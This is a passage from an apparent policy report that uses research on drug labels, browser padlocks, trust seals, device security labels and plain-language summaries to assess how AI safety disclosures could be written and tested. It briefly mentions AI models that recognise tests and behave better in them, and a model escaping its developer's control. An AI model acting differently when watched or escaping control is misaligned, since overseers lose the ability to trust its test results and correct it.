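This result is encouraging for AI disclosures because a model's safety test score is also a surrogate, for how the model behaves in ordinary use. A disclosure could explain that models sometimes recognise tests and may behave better in them, in about as many words as the trial's explanations used. Even after the explanation, though, 47% of participants didn't choose the older heartburn drug. The choices were hypothetical, a weakness that Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties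 about drug benefits* (2011) mentions. Participants also had a better-supported alternative in front of them, which someone reading one developer's safety page usually doesn't have.

The disclaimer on dietary supplements has been much less successful at correcting beliefs about approval. Since the 1990s, American law has let companies make claims such as "supports healthy joints" without first proving them to the FDA. The label must state that the agency has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. Yet in a 2002 Harris poll, 59% of Americans believed that a government agency had to approve supplements before companies could sell them. In a 2015 *Health Affairs* review of research on the disclaimer, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that it does not reliably communicate what it is supposed to.

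Even people who notice the disclaimer can misread it. They could take "not evaluated" to mean that an evaluation is pending, or that the product is too harmless to need one. The phrase also refers only to the claim on the packet, so a careful reader might wrongly infer that the FDA has checked that the supplement itself works. Like privacy policies on websites, the disclaimer appears on good and bad products alike, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart.

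The heartburn explanation probably did better because it gave people a reason to prefer one of the drugs in front of them. A standard line on every chatbot that "no regulator has approved this model" would be more like the supplement disclaimer. If AI models ever received official approval, it could mislead people too, and certificates on AI products carry a similar risk.

### Testing labels before the drug goes on sale

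Asking readers whether they understood a disclosure is a poor way for developers to test it, because people are poor judges of their own understanding. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Opportunities for Improving Patient and Provider Engagement About Medication Information* (2025), a report for the FDA, describes a national poll in which 78% of respondents said it was easy to find and understand the important points in the information that came with their medicines. In focus groups, 21 patients rated their own understanding at 4 out of 5 on average. Ten doctors and other health workers rated their patients' understanding at 2.55.

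The moderators then asked the patients to find particular facts about their own medicines, and many missed important ones, especially about side effects and interactions with other drugs. One woman learned from the sheet that she had been eating a food she was supposed to avoid. The groups were small, but the results support the health workers' view rather than the patients'.

The FDA is stricter about nonprescription medicines, which people buy without a doctor to explain them. By law, the label's wording must be "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual", a standard with no equivalent in SB 53. The agency sometimes requires the company to prove this with a comprehension test, and its *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) explains how to run one.

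The company first lists its communication objectives, the points that people must understand to use the drug safely. The primary objectives are those where a mistake would do the most harm, such as the right dose, who must not take the drug and when to stop. The company doesn't have to test every sentence on the label, but it must choose the objectives before the study begins, which stops it from reporting only the questions that people got right.

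It then sets a target for each primary objective, also in advance. The more dangerous the misunderstanding, the higher the target should be. To pass, the company must show that the true rate of comprehension is probably above the target, allowing for chance in who took part. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ participants answer correctly, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$\hat p - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

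and this figure has to exceed the target. Suppose the target is 80% and 300 people take part. If 250 of them answer correctly, the rate is 83.3%, but the lower limit is about 79.1% and the label fails. With 255 correct answers the rate is 85%, the lower limit is about 81%, and it passes. A company that wants to pass therefore needs a comfortably clear label or a large sample.

The questions mostly ask people to apply the label to a case. One of the FDA's examples asks how many teaspoons Jennifer should give her son, who is 8 and weighs 52 pounds. Another asks whether it is okay for John, who has diabetes, to take the drug. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of being right about John, so the interviewer then asks why. The FDA also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know the answer tend to pick whatever sounds responsible. "Check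 the answer with an expert" would attract the same guesses in a test of an AI disclosure.

Finally, the study has to include enough people with limited literacy to report their results separately. Researchers measure literacy with a short reading test because years of schooling are a poor measure of it. The FDA recommends writing labels at an American fourth or fifth grade reading level (about age ten) and never above eighth grade. OpenAI's safety overview uses the term "Pareto improvement" and would probably not meet that standard.

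The test has two weaknesses. Like the privacy label studies, it doesn't show whether people would read the text unprompted. It also has no control group. If 95% of people answer that a pregnant woman shouldn't take a certain drug, many of them may have believed that before they saw the label. A developer who used the test could get an equally high score by asking whether people should double-check a chatbot's medical advice, which most sensible adults would answer correctly without reading anything. Giving the same questions to people who haven't seen the text would show how much of the score is due to the text.

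According to the FDA, comprehension doesn't predict behaviour. A company may also have to run a self-selection study, in which people decide whether the drug is suitable for them given their medical history, and an actual use study, in which they take it home. A woman might know that the label rules out people with high blood pressure and still buy the drug because she thinks hers is only slightly raised. For a chatbot, the corresponding question is whether someone who understands that it can make up facts recognises the risk in the legal question they are about to ask.

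### The naloxone label

Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, and the person who gives it is often a frightened friend or relative with only minutes to act. Drug companies normally design and test nonprescription labels themselves. To speed this up, the FDA designed a model label and arranged for outside researchers to test it under the 2010 guidance. *CONFER OMB Approval Request Memorandum*, a planning document for the study, names two contractors, RTI International for its experience with vulnerable groups and Concentrics Research for its experience with labels. Each drug company would then add its own product details and run the final tests of how people use the product.

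The communication objectives in this case are largely emergency steps, such as recognising an overdose, giving a dose, calling an ambulance and giving another dose if the person doesn't wake up. A scenario question might describe a man who is still unconscious three minutes after the first dose and ask what his sister should do next. Someone who answers "wait for the ambulance" has not understood when to give another dose, even if they can repeat the label's wording.

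The FDA announced in January 2019 that more than 700 people had taken part in testing the label, including people who used heroin or prescription opioids, their friends and families, teenagers and members of the general public. It concluded that they understood the label well overall. In March 2023 it approved Narcan, a nasal spray, as the first naloxone product for sale without a prescription. Neither the test results nor the approval shows how well bystanders follow the label in a real overdose, which would be very hard to study.

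This division of labour would suit AI. A regulator or research institute could write and test the explanations that every developer needs, such as what it means for a model to recognise a test, and developers would add their own results. Developers would still have to test the finished text, since a clear template can become confusing once a company has filled it in. The method works best when readers can act on what they read, as bystanders can with every line of the naloxone label. It would work less well for risks that lay readers can do nothing about, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

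### The European leaflet test

Since 2005, European Union law has required companies to consult patients about the leaflet inside a medicine's packet and to make sure it is clear and easy to use. Companies usually do this with interviews. An interviewer gives someone the leaflet and asks perhaps 12 to 15 questions about its most important points. For each question, the person has to find the information and then explain it in their own words. After a small pilot, a typical test involves 20 people in two rounds of ten.

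Guidance from the European Commission sets the pass mark for each point. At least 90% of participants should find the information, and 90% of those who find it should understand it. Overall, then,

$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81,$$

so 81% of all participants should both find and understand the point. In a group of 20, that means 18 who find it and about 16 who also understand it. Scoring the two steps separately tells the company what to fix. If only 12 people find the maximum dose but all 12 understand it, the wording is fine and the company should move it or give it a better heading.

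Twenty people are too few to establish how well the public understands a leaflet. If 16 of them succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to 94%, so the leaflet would fail the FDA's rule if the target were 80%. If only 65% of all readers would grasp a point, there is still about a 12% chance that at least 16 of 20 participants will. But small rounds are good for finding problems. If 30% of readers would stumble over a sentence, the chance that at least one of ten participants does so is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%. The company can then rewrite the sentence before the next round. A developer could test a safety page this way in about a week, so the effort required is a weak reason not to.

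More seriously, the test covers only what the company has put in the leaflet. Guidance from the European Medicines Agency, reproduced in *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians*, lets companies include information on benefits "on a case-by-case basis" but doesn't generally require it. Patients could score 100% on a leaflet without knowing whether the drug is likely to help them. An AI developer could likewise publish a page that readers understand perfectly but that leaves out the evidence against its model.

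### What drug labels have behind them

Even a badly written drug label usually rests on evidence that AI safety disclosures lack. Drug trials can record what happens to patients, such as whether they have a heart attack, although many measure only surrogates such as blood pressure. AI developers mostly report how a model behaves in tests they designed themselves. They could measure more outcomes than they do, such as how often chatbot users act on wrong medical advice, but they can't wait for catastrophes to happen to measure how often they occur.

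Drug trials also usually have a comparison group. OpenAI compares its new models with its old ones, which shows whether the models are improving but not what difference access to them makes. For some kinds of misuse, researchers can measure that difference with an uplift study, in which some novices attempt part of a dangerous task with the model's help and others have only the internet. The results would fit into the two columns of a drug facts box. No similar experiment exists for loss of control.

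The third advantage is that a regulator checks the text. Drug companies write their own labels, much as AI developers write their own system cards, but can't use them until the FDA has reviewed the evidence and approved the wording. No American or European authority approves an AI safety overview before a developer publishes it.

However, drug labels often leave out information that patients need, even when it appears in the FDA's longer reviews. Rozerem, a sleeping pill, was studied in about 3,500 patients, and the leader of the FDA's review team wrote that its effect was "of marginal clinical significance" and that patients didn't seem to notice any benefit. Schwartz and Woloshin found that the approved label omitted these doubts. Wang and colleagues cite research which found that labels for new cancer drugs included fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had considered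 important.

The FDA has been slow to improve the drug information patients receive. Its advisers and Congress asked it to consider drug facts boxes, and by 2013 it had replied that it needed another three to five years to study the evidence. In 2026 Wang and colleagues, including Woloshin, were still arguing for the boxes.

The agency is instead working on a one-page sheet called Patient Medication Information, which it proposed in May 2023. The sheet would replace medication guides and come with nearly every prescription drug that people take at home. The FDA's *Patient Medication Information (PMI)* explains that the agency would approve each sheet, and that researchers compared prototypes with one another and with current guides to see what patients understood and remembered. The FDA says the sheet would cover the essentials of using a drug safely and effectively, but doesn't promise figures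 on how well the drug works.

It is also unclear whether companies would have to test their sheets on patients. Pink Sheet's *One-Page Patient Medication Information Document Moves Forward Under Proposed Rule* reported that the FDA asked for comments on the value of such testing. Public Citizen, a consumer group, suggested changes to the rule on plain language and consumer testing.

In September 2025 the government listed the rule as a long-term action (Federal Register, *Unified Agenda*, 2025), which usually means it doesn't expect a decision within a year. *This Week at FDA* (Craven, 2026) reports that the government moved the rule to the final stage in August 2026, so the FDA's next planned step is to issue it. Companies would then have up to five years to comply.

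## Browser padlocks, website seals and device security labels

Google can change the address bar of its Chrome browser for millions of people at once and measure how their behavior changes, while American regulators have spent years deciding how to redesign a sheet of drug information. Research on browser security therefore includes large experiments on people's everyday browsing, a kind of study that is rare in research on disclosures.

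### What the padlock certified

Browsers began showing a padlock in the 1990s for websites that used HTTPS, a protocol that encrypts the connection. The padlock meant that nobody else on the network could read or alter what passed between the user and the site named in the address bar. It did not show whether the people who ran the site were honest. To get the usual kind of certificate for HTTPS, an owner only has to prove control of the web address, so a fraudster can get one for an address that resembles a bank's and receive victims' passwords over an encrypted connection.

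Banks and shops nevertheless told customers for years to look for the padlock, as Princeton CITP's *Web Browser Security User Interfaces* recalls. *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (Felt, Reeder and colleagues, 2016) explains that certificates were once too hard to get for typical phishing sites, which are fake sites that collect passwords. The padlock was therefore some evidence that a site was honest, even though it didn't certify this. By 2023 nearly all phishing sites had a padlock, according to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), which announced that Google's browser team was retiring the icon.

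Suppose that 1% of websites are fraudulent, and that 30% of honest sites and 2% of fraudulent ones have a padlock. The share of fraudulent sites among those with a padlock is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.02}{0.01 \times 0.02 + 0.99 \times 0.30} \approx 0.07\%.$$

If the padlock spreads to 97% of honest sites and 95% of fraudulent ones, the share of padlocked sites that are fraudulent rises to 0.98%, almost the same as for websites in general. These rates are invented, but they show how a sign can stop being informative even though its official meaning stays the same.

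Google's announcement reported that only 11% of people in its research understood precisely what the padlock meant. The figure comes from *It builds trust with the customers*, in which von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users. Respondents could tick several meanings, and 11% ticked only a secure connection. Another 59% ticked it along with other meanings, such as that it was safe to enter data on the site, and 30% didn't tick it at all. So 70% knew what the padlock did, but most of them thought it did more. A developer that tested its safety page by counting right answers would get a figure like the 70% and miss the false beliefs that came with it.

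Giving people a list of plausible meanings also encourages them to tick too many. When Felt and colleagues asked 733 Chrome users to explain the green padlock in their own words, only about 3% said it meant the site was trustworthy. But these volunteers were mostly technology enthusiasts, and more than a third gave answers such as "security", which are too vague to rule out the same mistake.

Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also showed people a page from an unfamiliar online shop. Among those who mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, 88% of those who misunderstood the icon thought the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

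### The banking study

When a fake site has no padlock, the padlock protects people only if they notice that it is missing. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tested this in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* with 67 customers of one bank, nearly all of them students. Participants logged in each time to look up details such as the date of their last statement. Some used their own accounts, and others played a fictional customer with a test account.

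The researchers showed the customers three increasingly obvious signs of an attack. They first removed the padlock and "https" from the browser. At the next login, they also removed the picture each customer had chosen to help them recognise the bank's real site, and put a maintenance notice in its place (with "maintenance" misspelt). Finally, they replaced the login page with a full-page browser warning that advised people not to continue.

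| Sign of an attack | Entered password, all participants | Entered password, own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| No personal picture | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The totals shrink because the researchers dropped people whose behaviour they couldn't confirm. None of the 63 people refused to log in when the padlock was missing, so the true share who would refuse could be nearly 5% but is unlikely to be much higher. Only slightly more people refused when the picture was missing, although the bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it. The picture may even have done some harm, because one participant ignored the final warning after seeing the right one. Bank of America had told customers that if they recognised their picture, they would "know for sure" that the site was real.

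Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argued that the study exaggerated how often people ignore such signs. Volunteers in a university classroom want to please the researchers and finish the task, which here was to log in. They may also have assumed they were safe there. The most cautious people may have excluded themselves, since three refused to sign the consent form over privacy and five said they had forgotten their login details.

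A reader replied that people who forget passwords aren't necessarily hiding a worry about security. The objection also has a limited effect on the result, because even if all eight had used their own accounts and refused to log in without the picture, 23 of 33 people, or 70%, would still have entered their passwords. The complaint about obedience is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't explain why 14 of the 22 people using their own accounts stopped at the warning page when they were in the same classroom with the same task. They had already seen two earlier signs, which may also have influenced their decision to stop.

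A cheap measure can be worth having even if it protects only 8% of people, but a bank that relies on one shouldn't tell customers that it makes them certain.

People in the study who played a role behaved significantly less carefully than those whose own accounts were at stake. An online experiment that tests a disclosure by asking people to imagine using a chatbot for a medical question may similarly underestimate how carefully they would read about the chatbot's risks if they were ill.

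### Choosing the word "Secure"

In 2015 Felt and colleagues set out to find better security symbols for Chrome. The browser marked unencrypted sites with an icon like a blank page, and only 21% of the 596 people who explained that icon said it meant that something wasn't secure. The researchers tested eight shapes in five colours, then paired three of the icons with seven wordings each and showed the combinations to 6,462 Americans.

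Chrome adopted a green padlock with "Secure" for encrypted connections and "Not secure" for the rest. When the padlock appeared with "Secure", 12% of people felt not at all safe about the website, compared with 23% when it appeared with "https". For ordinary unencrypted sites, 58% felt not at all safe when they saw "Not secure", compared with 40% when they saw "http". The share who said they would browse normally was 9% with "Not secure" and 21% with "http".

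These labels probably helped people tell encrypted connections from unencrypted ones. But people were asked how safe they felt about the *website*, and the test included no encrypted site run by criminals, so a wording that reassured them about every padlocked site, including fraudulent ones, would have scored well.

### Hiding the company's name

Some website owners paid for a more thorough check and received an extended validation certificate, which made browsers show the company's legal name beside the web address. This came closer to what users wanted to know than the padlock did, though the legal name wasn't always familiar. The personal finance site Mint, for example, appeared as "Intuit Inc."

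In January 2019, Google hid these names from 1% of Chrome users and compared them with another 1% who still saw them (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019, *The Web’s Identity Crisis*). Each group included millions of people, none of whom had been asked to think about security.

| On sites with these certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
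| Form submissions per 100 page visits | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Offers to fill in a saved payment card that users accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Among the 20 most visited sites with such certificates, one had significantly fewer visits from people who couldn't see the name, but that count didn't adjust for how much people browsed overall.

The experiment used real sites, so it couldn't measure how many people a fake site would have fooled. But it reproduced what a user would see on a perfect copy of a bank's site that lacked only the company name, and people behaved almost exactly as they did when the name was there. French shoppers had likewise kept buying food that lacked the new nutrition labels. Thompson and colleagues also tested wrong information in a survey of 1,242 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some of them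 a login page with the wrong country beside the company's name, such as Russia for PayPal. These people felt about as comfortable logging in as those who saw the right country, and no more than 8% in any group remarked on the wrong country.

### Marking danger instead of safety

Google concluded that indicators should warn people of problems rather than confirm that all is well. In their conference slides, Thompson and colleagues compare a "check engine" light with an "engine OK" light. Cars have the first because drivers notice a light that comes on when something is wrong, but would soon stop looking at one that was nearly always lit. Google had announced in 2018 that it would remove Chrome's positive signs "so that the default unmarked state is secure" (quoted in von Zezschwitz). It dropped the word "Secure" first and kept the padlock for several more years.

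In September 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock in the address bar with a "tune" icon, a pair of sliders that commonly stands for settings. On iPhones, where tapping the padlock did nothing, Google planned to remove it without a replacement. Chrome still labels unencrypted sites "Not secure". The padlock remains in the menu that the tune icon opens, beside the connection details, where it refers more narrowly to the connection.

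The change became practical only once encryption was normal. In 2013, 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS, so a warning on the rest would have appeared almost everywhere and people would have learned to ignore it. According to the Chromium Blog, more than 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used HTTPS by 2023, so a warning on the others could stand out.

Removing a familiar sign can also cause unjustified alarm. In the survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, 74% of people said they would probably continue with an order from the unfamiliar shop when they saw a padlock, compared with 53% when they saw the tune icon and 50% when they saw no icon. About a quarter of those who saw no padlock mentioned that it was missing. Nobody in the banking study did, but people in the survey had just been asked to judge the shop's security.

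The researchers then showed everyone Chrome's information panel, which states that the connection is secure. Among people who had noticed the missing icon, the share who would continue rose from 17% to 78%. The researchers see this as a reason to put details in a panel that is easy to find, and the panel did correct a false alarm about the connection. But it contained no evidence that the shop was honest. An accurate sentence in plain language seems to have reassured people about something it didn't cover, much as the icon did. The survey included no dishonest shop, so it can't show whether the panel would have reassured people as much about a fraudulent one.

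Marking danger has its own weaknesses. A browser can tell automatically whether a connection is encrypted, but it can warn about a fraudulent site only after someone has identified it. Until then, the fraudulent site is unmarked, just like an honest one. People may not read much into the lack of a warning, since only 6% of respondents mentioned it when explaining their opinion of the shop. Warnings also differ greatly in how well they work. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) cite research in which users clicked through 33% of Firefox's security warnings and 70% of Chrome's.

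The approach also depends on who applies the mark. Google's Chrome labels other people's websites "Not secure", whereas an AI developer would have to put a warning on its own product. An app store or a regulator could apply the warning more credibly, provided nearly every model had the same basic safeguard and outsiders could check for it.

### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

Website owners who wanted to appear trustworthy could also display a seal from a certifying company. TRUSTe, the best known, certified sites' privacy practices. Benjamin Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that used automated tests to look for harmful websites. Among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's ratings, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

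This happens through a process economists call adverse selection. Visitors first see the seal on dozens of honest sites, have no trouble and come to trust it. The seal then helps dubious sites most, because a famous shop already has its customers' trust and gains little from another logo. So dubious sites are more likely to apply. The certifier has little incentive to reject them because, as Edelman (2006) points out, it earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. If it checks only lightly, many of them get through, and sites with the seal end up less trustworthy on average than sites without it.

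Let $a$ be the share of sites that apply and $p$ the share of applicants that pass, with subscripts for dubious and honest sites. The seal is a bad sign when

$$a_{\text{dubious}} \times p_{\text{dubious}} > a_{\text{honest}} \times p_{\text{honest}}.$$

If untrustworthy sites are six times as likely as trustworthy ones to apply, the certifier must approve them at less than a sixth of the rate for trustworthy sites for the seal to be evidence that a site is trustworthy. Edelman's figures imply that an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal.

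TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding. It said that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had first had to make changes. This could all be true without contradicting Edelman. If 88 of 100 applicants passed and 5.4% of those were untrustworthy, TRUSTe would have certified about 5 untrustworthy sites. If all 12 that failed were untrustworthy too, it would have caught roughly 70% of the bad applicants. The certified sites would still be worse on average than websites in general, because so many bad sites had applied.

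A better objection is that the two organisations were judging different things. A site can follow its stated privacy policy and still pester people with unwanted software, though visitors who saw a "trust" seal were unlikely to draw that distinction. Edelman also disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Larger commercial sites may have more reason to buy a seal and more opportunities to misbehave, but Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that the difference persisted among complex commercial sites. Nearly 95% of sites with the seal were fine, so these findings don't mean that people should have avoided them.

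Strict checks can prevent adverse selection. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat tougher requirements, appeared to offer consumers better assurance, according to Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo*. But its reviews took a lot of work, and only 600 to 700 sites had its seal, compared with more than 2,400 for TRUSTe. Certifiers would have more reason to be strict if they earned the same fee whether an applicant passed or failed, or had to compensate people cheated by a certified site.

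If a law makes every site apply for a seal, honest and dubious sites apply at the same rate, so sealed sites can't be less trustworthy on average than unsealed ones unless dubious sites pass more easily. The seal will still be nearly useless if the checks are lax. A low price also helps, because small honest sites may otherwise be unable to afford a seal that a profitable fraudulent site can.

In the French supermarket trial, manufacturers with poor products instead had reason to stay out, because the labels would have shown that their products were poor. Careless AI developers would similarly seek or avoid a voluntary safety seal depending on whether its checks could detect their carelessness.

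### Security labels for connected devices

Governments are now trying labels on internet-connected products such as cameras, speakers and routers, which criminals can break into if the manufacturer has been careless. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues asked 1,371 people about individual facts that such a label might state (*Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers’ Risk Perception*, 2021). The facts generally raised or lowered people's sense of risk as intended. For instance, people saw more risk when told that the company would sell their data. The facts had more effect on how risky a device seemed than on whether people wanted to buy it.

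Some participants took security updates as a bad sign, reasoning that a device whose software needed repairs could not be secure, according to SoS-VO's *CyLab's IoT Security and Privacy Label Effectively Conveys Risk, Study Finds*. But nearly all software has flaws, and a manufacturer that keeps fixing them is usually the safer choice. A developer that publishes the faults it has found and corrected in its AI model could likewise look worse than one that never checked for any.

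The team later tested whether people would pay for security by giving 180 participants choices with money at stake (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, 2023). Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) describes one choice, between a $15 coupon towards a smart speaker with automatic security updates and a $35 coupon towards a speaker with none. Choosing the safer speaker meant giving up $20. Participants were willing to pay a premium for better protection. Their choices are stronger evidence than stated preferences, but the labels were the main difference between the products, and few real shoppers would study them so closely.

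The US label, the Cyber Trust Mark, has not yet been properly tested in shops. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the voluntary scheme and adopted its rules in 2024. Neenan (2026) reports that the agency paused the programme in June 2025 over the business ties to China of its lead administrator, UL Solutions, which stepped down that December. The FCC (2026) chose the ioXt Alliance as a replacement on 13 April 2026, but still had to finalise how the scheme would work. Even when it starts, the mark will protect careless shoppers only if they notice when a device doesn't have it, because manufacturers can choose not to take part.

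Singapore is much further ahead. Its scheme, which began in 2020 and rates devices on four levels, covered 870 products by mid-February 2026, according to the digital ministry (MDDI) factsheet *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026). Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels* (2026) reports that several countries recognise the labels, most recently Japan, whose agreement took effect on 1 June.

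The label is voluntary for most products, but every home router sold in Singapore must reach at least Level 1, which requires unique default passwords and software updates. The government will raise this minimum to Level 2 by the end of 2027. A compulsory minimum protects people who never look at the label, and careless manufacturers can't avoid it by staying out of the scheme. It also makes the lowest permitted grade uninformative, because every router legally on sale must meet at least that standard.

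According to Cybersecurity Magazine, Singapore judges the scheme by how many products have labels, whether products move to higher levels and whether consumers know about it. Products moving to higher levels is useful evidence that manufacturers are responding. But awareness could rise without anyone buying a safer device, just as almost everyone knew about the padlock. A survey could instead show shoppers a Level 1 camera and a Level 4 camera and ask which attacks each can resist.

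## Plain-language summaries of science and of AI risk assessments

Unlike a padlock or a security level, a plain-language safety disclosure is mostly prose, so its wording could change readers' trust even if its facts stay the same. Research on labels can't settle whether this happens. In the drug facts box trials, for instance, the simpler page also contained figures that the other page lacked. Science communication researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of wording, because they can describe the same finding once for specialists and once for lay readers.

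### Easy texts and confident readers

In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) ran two experiments in which lay people read short arguments for scientific claims. The arguments were written to seem either difficult, with many technical terms, or easy, with those terms translated into everyday words. The claims were fictitious so that participants would have few prior opinions about them. After an easy text, people agreed more with the claim, felt surer of their own judgement and were less inclined to ask an expert. Members of the team later described the effects on how people judge claims as medium to large.

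*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a later experiment that used real journalism. In it, 73 Germans considered health questions from an imaginary friend, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each person read two articles from publications for specialists and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. Both kinds of article made people believe the claims more, but the popular ones were more persuasive. They also left readers with "a weaker desire to consult a more knowledgeable person", according to the researchers, who are quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. The articles differed in content as well as wording, and a tabloid may leave readers unaware of doubts that a specialist publication mentions.

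In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021), 43 German students read four texts about the causes of climate change, two easy and two difficult. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann and colleagues, 2025), 179 students watched two-minute cartoons about four real psychology studies. The script was either the study's scientific abstract or a plain-language summary. All ratings below are on scales from 1 to 7.

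| | Easy text (2021) | Difficult text (2021) | Plain video (2025) | Scientific video (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the author or study | 4.33 | 3.49 | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| Confidence in one's own judgement | 3.95 | 3.28 | 3.52 | 3.11 |
| Wish to consult an expert | 4.28 | 4.63 | n/a | n/a |
| Able to decide without more information | n/a | n/a | 3.14 | 2.92 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the last. In the video study, the effects were modest: the choice of script accounted for about 7% of the variation in credibility ratings and 3% of the variation in confidence. Average confidence stayed below the midpoint of the scale in all four columns, so easy wording made people less doubtful but, on average, still not confident. Salzmann and colleagues first showed some participants a 4.5-minute video explaining the effect and how to resist it, but the video made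 no measurable difference.

Neither study tested whether people had understood more. Salzmann and colleagues asked viewers to rate how comprehensible the videos were, and the plain ones averaged 5.68, compared with 5.13 for the others. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler had 26 other students rate their texts in advance. Someone who follows an argument better may be justified in judging it a little more confidently. The researchers argue that the topic remains as complex as before, and that understanding a short passage doesn't supply the background knowledge needed to check it. This seems right for a 240-word text on climate science, but without a measure of how accurate people's judgements were, we can't tell how much of the extra confidence was unearned.

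The climate study comes closest to measuring accuracy, though it wasn't designed to. All 43 students firmly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Two of the texts they read attributed climate change to human causes (methane emissions and deforestation) and two to natural ones (solar cycles and changes in the Earth's orbit). Easy wording increased agreement with the human causes but had no significant effect on agreement with the natural ones. It therefore made the claims with better scientific support more persuasive, but apparently only because the students already believed them. People sceptical about climate change might have shown the reverse pattern. This suggests that easy wording on an AI developer's safety page will mostly persuade readers who already think well of the developer.

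Easy wording can also make false claims more persuasive. Salzmann and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Scharrer's team showed participants plausible but false scientific claims, some with a warning that independent fact-checkers disputed them. The warnings lowered agreement, but participants found the easy versions more persuasive than the difficult ones with or without a warning. This is a clear reassurance effect because the claims were false.

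In the largest of these studies, *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, easier writing did not make lay readers trust the summaries more, but a scientific style did. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues had 1,467 lay readers read four short summaries each, and varied separately how easy the writing was and how scientific it seemed. Popular articles are usually both easier and less scientific in style, so the two effects may partly cancel out in practice. It is therefore unsettled whether easy wording makes a source more credible in general. Either way, a developer could raise trust in a safety page through style alone, by making it sound friendly or like a journal article.

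### Simple summaries of scientific papers

*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) tested comprehension directly. The journal *PNAS* asks scientists to write a short "significance statement" for non-specialists alongside the abstract. Markowitz compared 34,584 of these pairs and found that the statements were only slightly simpler than the abstracts. He then gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, 800 of the abstracts and the journal's instructions for authors, and it wrote simpler statements than the scientists had.

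In an experiment by Markowitz, 274 Americans each read three statements, some written by scientists and some simpler versions written by GPT-4. They rated whoever wrote the GPT-4 versions as more credible (4.72 against 4.47 out of 7) and more trustworthy (4.70 against 4.42), but slightly less intelligent. In a second experiment, 250 people each read five statements, answered a multiple-choice question about each one and summarised it in their own words. They understood the GPT-4 versions better, but the differences in credibility (4.81 against 4.73) and trustworthiness (4.71 against 4.64) were not statistically significant. So neither experiment showed that simple summaries reliably improved both understanding and credibility.

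The evidence for the gain in understanding is weaker than it looks. The gain came mainly from the readers' own summaries, which two OpenAI models graded for accuracy. Readers tend to borrow phrases from what they have just read, and a model might give higher grades to phrases that a related model wrote. The gain on the multiple-choice questions was not significant on its own. Markowitz also picked the pairs that differed most in their use of common words, so a typical rewrite would probably help less. GPT-4 wrote its version from the abstract without seeing the scientists' statement, so the two versions didn't always contain the same facts.

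### Understanding a claim and judging it

Markowitz presents the rise in credibility as a possible remedy for declining trust in scientists, while Scharrer and colleagues see similar changes as a danger. Their findings are compatible, because readers can understand a text's claims without being able to tell whether they are true.

Suppose one group reads a difficult version of a developer's claim that its safeguards work, and another group reads an easy version. Each reader then says whether the evidence for the claim is strong or weak, and how sure they are.

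| | Difficult version | Easy version |
|---|---|---|
| Can restate the claim | 40% | 70% |
| Judge the evidence correctly | 50% | 50% |
| Average confidence in that judgement | 55% | 70% |
| Overconfidence (confidence minus correct judgements) | 5 points | 20 points |

Markowitz's method would correctly detect the improvement in the first row, and Scharrer's would correctly detect the rise in confidence in the third. The easy version makes the claim clearer but doesn't help readers judge the evidence, perhaps because neither version explains how the developer tested the safeguards. Readers who find the text easy may infer that the subject is simple, or a smoothly written statement may seem more familiar to them and so more likely to be true. None of these researchers measured the outcome in the second row, which would require versions of the same text with stronger and weaker evidence.

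Readers are usually right to find *PNAS* authors credible, because their papers have passed peer review. A developer's account of its own product has often had no comparable check, so the same rise in credibility would be harder to justify.

Developers can't use a readability score to find out which effect they have produced. The Flesch Reading Ease score, one of the measures Markowitz used, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

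$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

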